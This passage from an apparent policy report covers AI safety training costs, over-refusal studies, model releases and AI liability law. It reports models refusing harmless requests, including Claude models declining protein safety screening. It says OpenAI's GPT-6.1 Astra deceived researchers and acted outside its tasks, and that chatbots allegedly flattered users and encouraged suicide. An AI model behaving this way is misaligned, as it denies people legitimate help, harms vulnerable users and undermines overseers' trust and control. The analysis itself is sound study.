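Training on short refusals made the model almost harmless but erased everything it had gained from learning to reason. Training on reasoned responses reduced its performance much less but left almost a third of its answers harmful. Results varied between models. For one derived from DeepSeek's R1, training on reasoned responses lowered the science test score by one point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. For another, the same training lowered the score by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers.

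The experiment shows how much damage careless safety training can do, but it is a poor guide to how much quality a commercial developer's model would lose. The extra training took 10 to 15 minutes and included nothing to maintain the model's other skills. Some of the "harmful" questions were also mild, such as one that asked for a Spanish swear word.

Later methods mostly remove this cost. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning problems together and corrected each step of the training. Let *g*ₛ be the change to the model that would most improve safety, and *g*ᵣ the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their product *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ is negative, the method replaces *g*ₛ with

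*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) *g*ᵣ

This removes only the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the safety change is (3, −1) and the reasoning change is (0, 1). The corrected safety change is (3, 0), which keeps most of the safety gain and no longer moves the second parameter against the reasoning change.

With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 73.4 to 73.8, while its average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3. Other safety methods lowered the same model's test average by up to nine points. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points. The largest model, DeepSeek's R1 with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a knowledge test, so size alone did not prevent a loss.

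### Needless refusals

Safety methods can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Tests of mathematics and coding don't detect this, because their questions don't look dangerous. Sun and colleagues therefore also gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, of the kind that asks how to "kill" a computer process. The table compares several safety methods by the share of these requests the model refused and by its average score on two tests of harmful requests.

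| Safety method | Harmless requests refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR², without extra harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with extra harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1 |

Every method that made the model reliably safe also made it refuse far more harmless requests. Adding harmless examples to SAVeR²'s training halved these refusals but lowered its safety score by three points, and the model still refused more than one in five harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model's good scores on reasoning and safety came from the version trained without those examples, which refused almost half of the harmless requests. The test requests are deliberately confusing, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals.

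Commercial models have the same problem in biology. In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests (*RefusalBench*, 2026). The requests came in sets of three with nearly identical wording. In each set, one request was about a harmless human protein, one about a dangerous germ, and one about a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent. When a model runs a chain of laboratory software, a single refusal stops the whole chain.

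The models that refused most often were not the best at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues scored each model by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of the riskiest ones it refused. Grok 4.20 came first with 0.79, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the riskiest requests. Nearly all the refusals by Anthropic's models gave the same reason, which suggests a standard filter rather than a judgement of each request. The scoring is flawed because it treats every refusal of a high-risk request as correct. One of those requests asked for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and an antidote might work the same way.

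*BioFirewall* (2026), a study of software that screens protein designs for danger, found that two newer Claude models often declined to do the screening. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 harmless items and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more in total and was much worse at telling the two groups apart. Because the screening was itself a safety check, the refusals made the product both less safe and less useful.

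Some of this loss of quality comes from training models to either comply fully or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes rewarding a model for the safety and helpfulness of its answer, instead of having it judge the user's intent. The model can then explain a topic in general terms and withhold the dangerous details. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5, which was trained this way, gave safer and more helpful answers than the earlier o3 to requests that could serve good or bad purposes. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways, but OpenAI reports similar gains in controlled experiments.

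### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Refusals are weak protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that contain its parameters. Anyone can then retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall it. The Chinese company Moonshot took a more drastic approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general coding.

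Moonshot also trained a similar version without the cuts, so their effect on hacking skill is unusually clear. That version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting software flaws, and the released model solved 81 percent. Kimi K3, the previous model, scored 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the new model's hacking skill came with general progress in coding. The cuts doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

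Moonshot said it wanted to avoid advancing the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open model. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so the cuts lowered Kimi's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. The cuts kept Moonshot from giving attackers a better model than they could already download, but did not reduce what attackers could already do.

The released model remained a strong product. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In December it led all open-weight models on a general index of ability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Neither Constantin nor Baptista reports a coding score for the unfiltered version, so it is unclear from their accounts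 whether the cuts also hurt ordinary programming.

Some legitimate users lost a useful capability, because defenders looking for flaws to repair need much the same skill as attackers. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations secure old software that gets little attention. Customers who want the missing skill can go to DeepSeek, so Moonshot gains little commercially from its restraint. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the release, too late to explain a decision about training data, but Moonshot may have expected governments to act.

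### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision a month earlier concerned honesty and obedience, which customers also want. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account of the internal tests, summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

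OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, where such faults matter most because a customer who lets a model work alone for hours cannot check each step. A false report or an unauthorised change to a company's files would be a defect in the ordinary commercial sense, so OpenAI had reason to hold the model back even if it expected no lawsuits.

The decision's known downside was a short delay. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, so it still had recent products to sell. The number of customers it lost to competitors in the meantime is unknown. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which implies that such delays may recur.

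ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 percent, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The evidence does not show that the extra safety work made the model stronger. Models across the industry were improving very fast, including those whose release had not been cancelled. The best models had scored under 1 percent on the same test in March, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent on the standard setup, on which GPT-6.2 scored 70.3. OpenAI may also have used the extra weeks for more training of every kind. Moonshot could measure the effect of its cuts because it had trained a version without them, but OpenAI has published no such comparison for GPT-6.2.

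## AI companies: lawsuits, new liability laws and the dispute over them

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. Character.AI, an American company whose chatbots play fictional characters, made its biggest safety change a year after a mother sued it over her son's death, and it went bankrupt within a year of that change.

### The first suits against Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI. Users could talk for hours with characters that other users had made, including imitations of people from films and television. Google later licensed the technology and rehired both founders.

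Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023. He became attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she argued that the company had designed the app to manipulate users by passing off a program as a real person, even a lover. Two Texas families sued that December over children aged 11 and 17. The families said a chatbot had suggested to one of the children that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

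The company reacted quickly, but with small changes. The week Garcia sued, it announced that it would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. Soon after the Texas suit, it announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Section 230 fits a chatbot poorly because the company's own software writes the messages.

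Garcia had also sued Google, and Conway allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a language model liable for whatever another firm builds with it. He expects such companies to respond by offering only their own products. The ruling assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and decided only that the claim could go forward, so it is weak evidence that suppliers would lose at trial. But the cost of defending lawsuits could drive suppliers away even if they win, as it did DuPont.

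Goldman's other main objection is that design and expression cannot be separated, because a chatbot's design is a choice about what it will say. He also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, since the Constitution bars the government from requiring them. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The ruling weakened that argument but did not settle the question for chatbots.

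### The ban on teenagers' chats

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, and limit them to two hours a day until then. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reports that the company said it acted partly because of questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven chatbot companies, and on 13 October California's governor had signed a law that lets people harmed by unsafe companion chatbots sue the operator. The lawsuits, the investigation and the new law all gave the company reason to restrict minors' use, so their effects can't be separated.

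The ban removed the product's main feature for teenagers but left them tools for making videos and stories with the characters. Adults kept the old product. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said it did not address the features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent. She also worried about how teenagers who relied on the characters would cope with suddenly losing them.

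In the first section's worked example, a firm under enough pressure pays for a redesign. Character.AI tried a redesign, a model for teenagers, but then gave up on that market. It may have concluded that no companion chatbot was safe enough for children, or that a safe one would not earn enough to cover the legal risk. Either way, the lawsuits probably protected some teenagers, but they are poor evidence that liability produced a better chatbot for them.

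Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms were not public, so other developers learned little from them, as with the confidential social media settlements.

### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company's finances suggest that operating costs mattered most.

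Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from Adams's declaration to the court. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1m on computing and $19.7m on staff, or about $9.5m a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3m in a month. Even if it had matched that every month and paid no lawyers, it would have lost more than $4m a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company itself said its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

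Lawsuits could still have harmed the company in ways these figures don't measure. Investors had valued it at $1bn in 2023, and the prospect of damages may have made it harder to raise more money. Adams also wrote that employees left because they doubted the company would survive. The ban on teenagers' chats may have cost it revenue, although nobody has published how much.

In December a buyer called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models at auction with a bid of over $32m, including $24.7m in cash. Disney, which had earlier demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters, won a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims for $20m. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Buyers in this kind of bankruptcy sale can usually take a company's assets free of its debts, so people with unsettled injury claims may have to share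 what is left with other creditors, who were owed more than $50m.

The bankruptcy gave the states some influence over the product. Because the sale needed a judge's approval, they could press for conditions even though the company had no money left to pay a penalty. Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and users' chat records, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company later announced that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

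Character.AI launched a product for lonely people and teenagers with few safeguards and added the main ones only after parents sued, so liability came too late to protect the first victims. A young firm that loses money every month has few assets to lose in a lawsuit. Smaller medical device firms also respond weakly to the threat of lawsuits, which suggests that the problem is common.

### The suits against OpenAI

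OpenAI, unlike Character.AI, can pay large damages. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and given him instructions. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

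More suits followed in November. In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve of them to be handled together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself.

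Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June. On 14 October 2026 eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also accuse it of designing the chatbot to flatter users and build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). By comparison with these eight, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits and a proposed class action against OpenAI in the same week as the eight states.

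The table sets OpenAI's main changes beside what was happening at the time.

| Date | OpenAI's change | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Withdraws an update that made ChatGPT too flattering | Complaints from users |
| September 2025 | Announces parental controls and a system to estimate users' ages | The Raine suit, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| October 2025 | Reports better answers to users in distress | The same suit and inquiry |
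| August 2026 | Launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit, and the start of Meta's trial over teenagers |

OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raine suit, before any court had ruled. Its announcement about users' ages came on the day that Adam's father and Megan Garcia testified to the Senate. The timing is good evidence that legal and political pressure together prompted the changes, or at least determined when OpenAI announced them. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update within a week, months before the first suit, because the fault was easy to see and annoyed paying customers. A company has much less commercial reason to fix a fault that harms a small number of vulnerable users and pleases many others.

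Some of the changes made the product better by OpenAI's own measures. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), the company reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. On a test of difficult conversations about self-harm, a new version of its model gave acceptable answers 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose both the test and the definition of an acceptable answer, and the results do not show how many users avoided harm because of the changes.

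When the age system cannot confidently estimate a user's age, it applies the settings for under-18s, according to iPhone in Canada's *ChatGPT Gets Teen Safety Mode with Age Prediction, Parental Controls* (2025). Adults it misjudges therefore get a more restricted product. But unlike Character.AI, OpenAI kept teenagers as customers. It had the money to build a version for them, as Meta and Google did under Britain's Children's Code, and its chatbot has uses, such as schoolwork, that do not depend on companionship.

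### New laws and proposals

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for the EU the question that Judge Conway answered only in part. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

The directive imposes strict liability for injury, damaged property, lost personal data and medically recognised psychological harm. The last of these matters for chatbots. A maker can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through updates. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, or if a case is so complex that the claimant would struggle to prove it, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, and the company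 must then show otherwise. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, such as when an AI system wrongly rejects loan applications. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over such harm when someone was at fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of these harms must rely on national fault rules, which differ between countries.

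The United States has no federal law on AI liability, so the suits against OpenAI rest mainly on state law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. It would let the federal government, states and injured people sue developers over defective design and inadequate warnings, and stop developers from using contracts with users to escape liability. Companies that deploy someone else's AI system would be liable mainly if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it. In autumn 2026 senators also pressed for liability for the misuse of AI.

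Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers a compliance defence. Those who published specified information about how a model works and its limits would be immune from many suits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals made while using it. The defence is based on the assumption that a professional can catch the error, which fits a lawyer checking a citation better than a teenager asking for comfort.

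Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. The provision may matter more for liability than the rest of the bill, because a broad version could remove the legal basis of suits like those against OpenAI without replacing it.

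### The argument over liability for misuse

There is almost no direct evidence on how liability affects AI innovation. Researchers have compared medical device and vaccine firms that faced a change in liability with similar firms that did not, but no study has done this for AI. The histories of Character.AI and OpenAI have no comparison group, and both companies faced pressure from regulators, politicians and the press at the same time as the lawsuits. The EU directive may offer a test if some countries adopt it late, but AI companies usually sell the same product across Europe. Both sides therefore rely mostly on theory and on evidence from other industries.

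Defenders of liability point to people who can be harmed by AI models without being customers of the companies that make them. When a criminal uses an AI model to lock a hospital's records, the hospital is in much the same position as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. It did not buy the product and cannot switch to a safer one. Competition gives developers a reason to please their customers, including the criminal, but no reason to protect the hospital.

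Andreessen Horowitz, a large American venture capital firm, warns that lawsuits over misuse would leave only large firms in the market. A small developer might win every case and still be unable to pay for its defence. Developers who publish their models' weights would be especially exposed, because they cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. The warning fits earlier cases in which legal risk drove suppliers away from implant makers and led Craigslist to close its personal ads. But Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the matter, since it invests in start-ups and led the $150m investment in Character.AI.

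Defenders can reply that the danger depends on the liability rule. Strict liability for misuse would make a developer pay for every crime its model assisted, while negligence would make it pay only if it had skipped a precaution, such as testing whether the model helps with attacks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence for general-purpose models partly because it takes better account of benefits that developers do not capture. Developers would still have to pay to defend suits under negligence, so small firms would also need a way to get weak cases dismissed early, like the one Congress gave suppliers of implant materials.

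Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would also extend negligence law in two ways. Courts would let people recover for emotional or financial harm when a model does something that would be serious wrongdoing in a human. And if a model did something close to a crime, or clearly failed to work as safely as people could expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong. The second change would help victims because an outsider can seldom show which step in a model's training caused its behaviour.

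Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, rejects liability as a replacement for regulation. Dean Ball's compromises and the Center for Humane Technology's framework both combine the two. The Character.AI case supports Marcus's position, since the threat of lawsuits did not prevent the first deaths. It also shows that lawsuits can fill a gap in regulation, because the company did not need a regulator's approval to launch.

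### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating their models' risks and from disclosing what they find. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" because society relies heavily on developers to discover dangers that nobody else has the access or skill to find.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in five chance that its model has a hidden fault that would do $100m of harm. A $1m test would reveal the fault, and repairing it would cost $30m. If the developer does not test, victims may struggle to prove carelessness, succeeding, say, one time in four.

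| Choice | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | 0.2 × 0.25 × $100m = $5m | 0.2 × $100m = $20m |
| Test and repair any fault | $1m + 0.2 × $30m = $7m | $7m |

The developer saves $2m by not testing, and society loses $13m. Testing and then hiding the result would be worse for the developer, because its own records would help victims win and might lead to punitive damages. If victims always won, not testing would cost the developer $20m, so it would test. Liability therefore discourages testing only when ignorance makes a company harder to sue, which is likely when the evidence of a fault is inside the company.

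In the Garcia case, for example, Google employees had raised concerns in 2021 that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Judge Conway treated this as support for the claim that Google knew the later product was defective. A cautious lawyer might conclude that employees should put fewer concerns in writing. In October 2026 the states suing OpenAI cited its own disclosures about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as evidence that its AI agents can commit computer crimes. Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests such agents. Plaintiffs could also cite OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent of users against it.

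No one has shown that AI companies test less because of these cases, and OpenAI published that figure while the Raine suit was pending. Courts could weaken the incentive not to test by treating a failure to test as carelessness in itself. In the example, raising the victims' chance of winning from 25 percent to more than 35 percent would make testing worthwhile. Ramakrishnan prefers to require the testing directly, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks. Requiring every company to run and report the same tests would also remove the disadvantage of being the only one to test.

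### Developers and operators

Many AI products involve two firms, a developer that trains a model and an operator that builds a service on it. Character.AI moved from developer towards operator as its money ran out, replacing its own models with adapted open-weight ones. The economists De Chiara, Manna and Singh have modelled whether developers or operators should pay for harm.

Suppose the developer can spend $1m on better training and prevent $3m of expected harm, and the operator can spend $1m on monitoring and prevent $2m. Both precautions are worth taking, but if one company pays for all the harm, only that company acts. If the developer pays a share *s* of the harm and the operator pays the rest, the developer acts when 3*s* is more than 1, and the operator acts when 2(1 − *s*) is more than 1. Both act if the developer's share is between a third and a half. With less valuable precautions,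 there might be no share that leads both to act, and a court would do better to ask whether each had taken reasonable care.

The right split of liability also depends on whether the developer and the operator can both pay. If the operator is close to bankruptcy, owing half the damages will not influence its behavior, and the victim will not receive that half. This is a reason to place more of the liability on the developer, as Garcia tried to do by suing Google. But a developer that cannot tell careful operators from careless ones may refuse to serve any of them, as the polymer companies did with implant makers.

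### Whether insurers will cover AI

Compulsory insurance, which Rogers proposed for small device makers, would work for AI only if insurers were willing to sell it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

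Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests AI agents against a safety standard before insuring them. Because a firm would have to pass these tests to get cover, such a policy could influence design, which the liability insurance of the 1970s rarely did.

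The largest developers have limited insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy disputed the amount. It also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. Exclusions are likely to hurt small developers more. A business that can't insure its chatbot will want a supplier that promises to cover its losses, and a large company's promise is worth more. This gives some support to Andreessen Horowitz's prediction, although the advantage to large firms here comes from insurers' caution and would exist under any liability rule.

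Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a loss of $400m at one company, but not a fault in an AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at the same time. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict how many there will be. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and a single mistake in it could affect them all on the same day.

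### Harm larger than the firm

Damages cannot adequately deter a firm from causing a catastrophe that costs more than the firm is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100bn runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $10tn of damage. A precaution costing $1bn a year would halve the risk. It would save society an expected 0.0005 × $10tn, or $5bn a year, so it is worthwhile. But the developer can pay at most $100bn, so the precaution would reduce its expected damages by only 0.0005 × $100bn, or $50m a year. The developer therefore has no financial reason to take it.

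Higher damages make no difference, because the firm is already liable for a hundred times what it owns. Changing from negligence to strict liability does not help either. In this example, the firm would need to be worth $2tn before the precaution paid for itself. Its managers may have other reasons to be careful, since the catastrophe would affect them too, but a company that spends $1bn a year on a risk its rivals ignore is at a competitive disadvantage.

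Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers can pay. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held about $735bn of capital in mid-2025, according to Aon. That is about a fourteenth of the damage in the example, and it must also cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to account for catastrophes that no court could make a firm pay for. In the example, the firm escapes liability for expected harm of 0.001 × $9.9tn, or $9.9bn a year. If the same carelessness also caused ten smaller accidents a year, a court could add $990m to the damages in each. Halving the risk would then save the firm the full $5bn, so it would take the precaution.

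The proposal depends on frequent small accidents with the same cause as the large one. If there were only one every ten years, the punitive damages would have to be $99bn, nearly everything the firm owns. Some catastrophes might also come without any earlier accident of the same kind. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If each small accident did $10m of harm, the awards in the example would be 99 times the compensation.

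For harm on this scale, someone has to be able to require precautions before an accident, as in nuclear power, where the regulator can shut down a plant that has not yet hurt anybody. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to show that a model was safe enough before releasing it, and perhaps before using it inside the company. Like premarket approval, the rule would burden new firms most, and regulators would have to judge a technology that changes faster than medical devices do. Limiting the rule to the few companies training the most powerful models would spare most small developers that burden.
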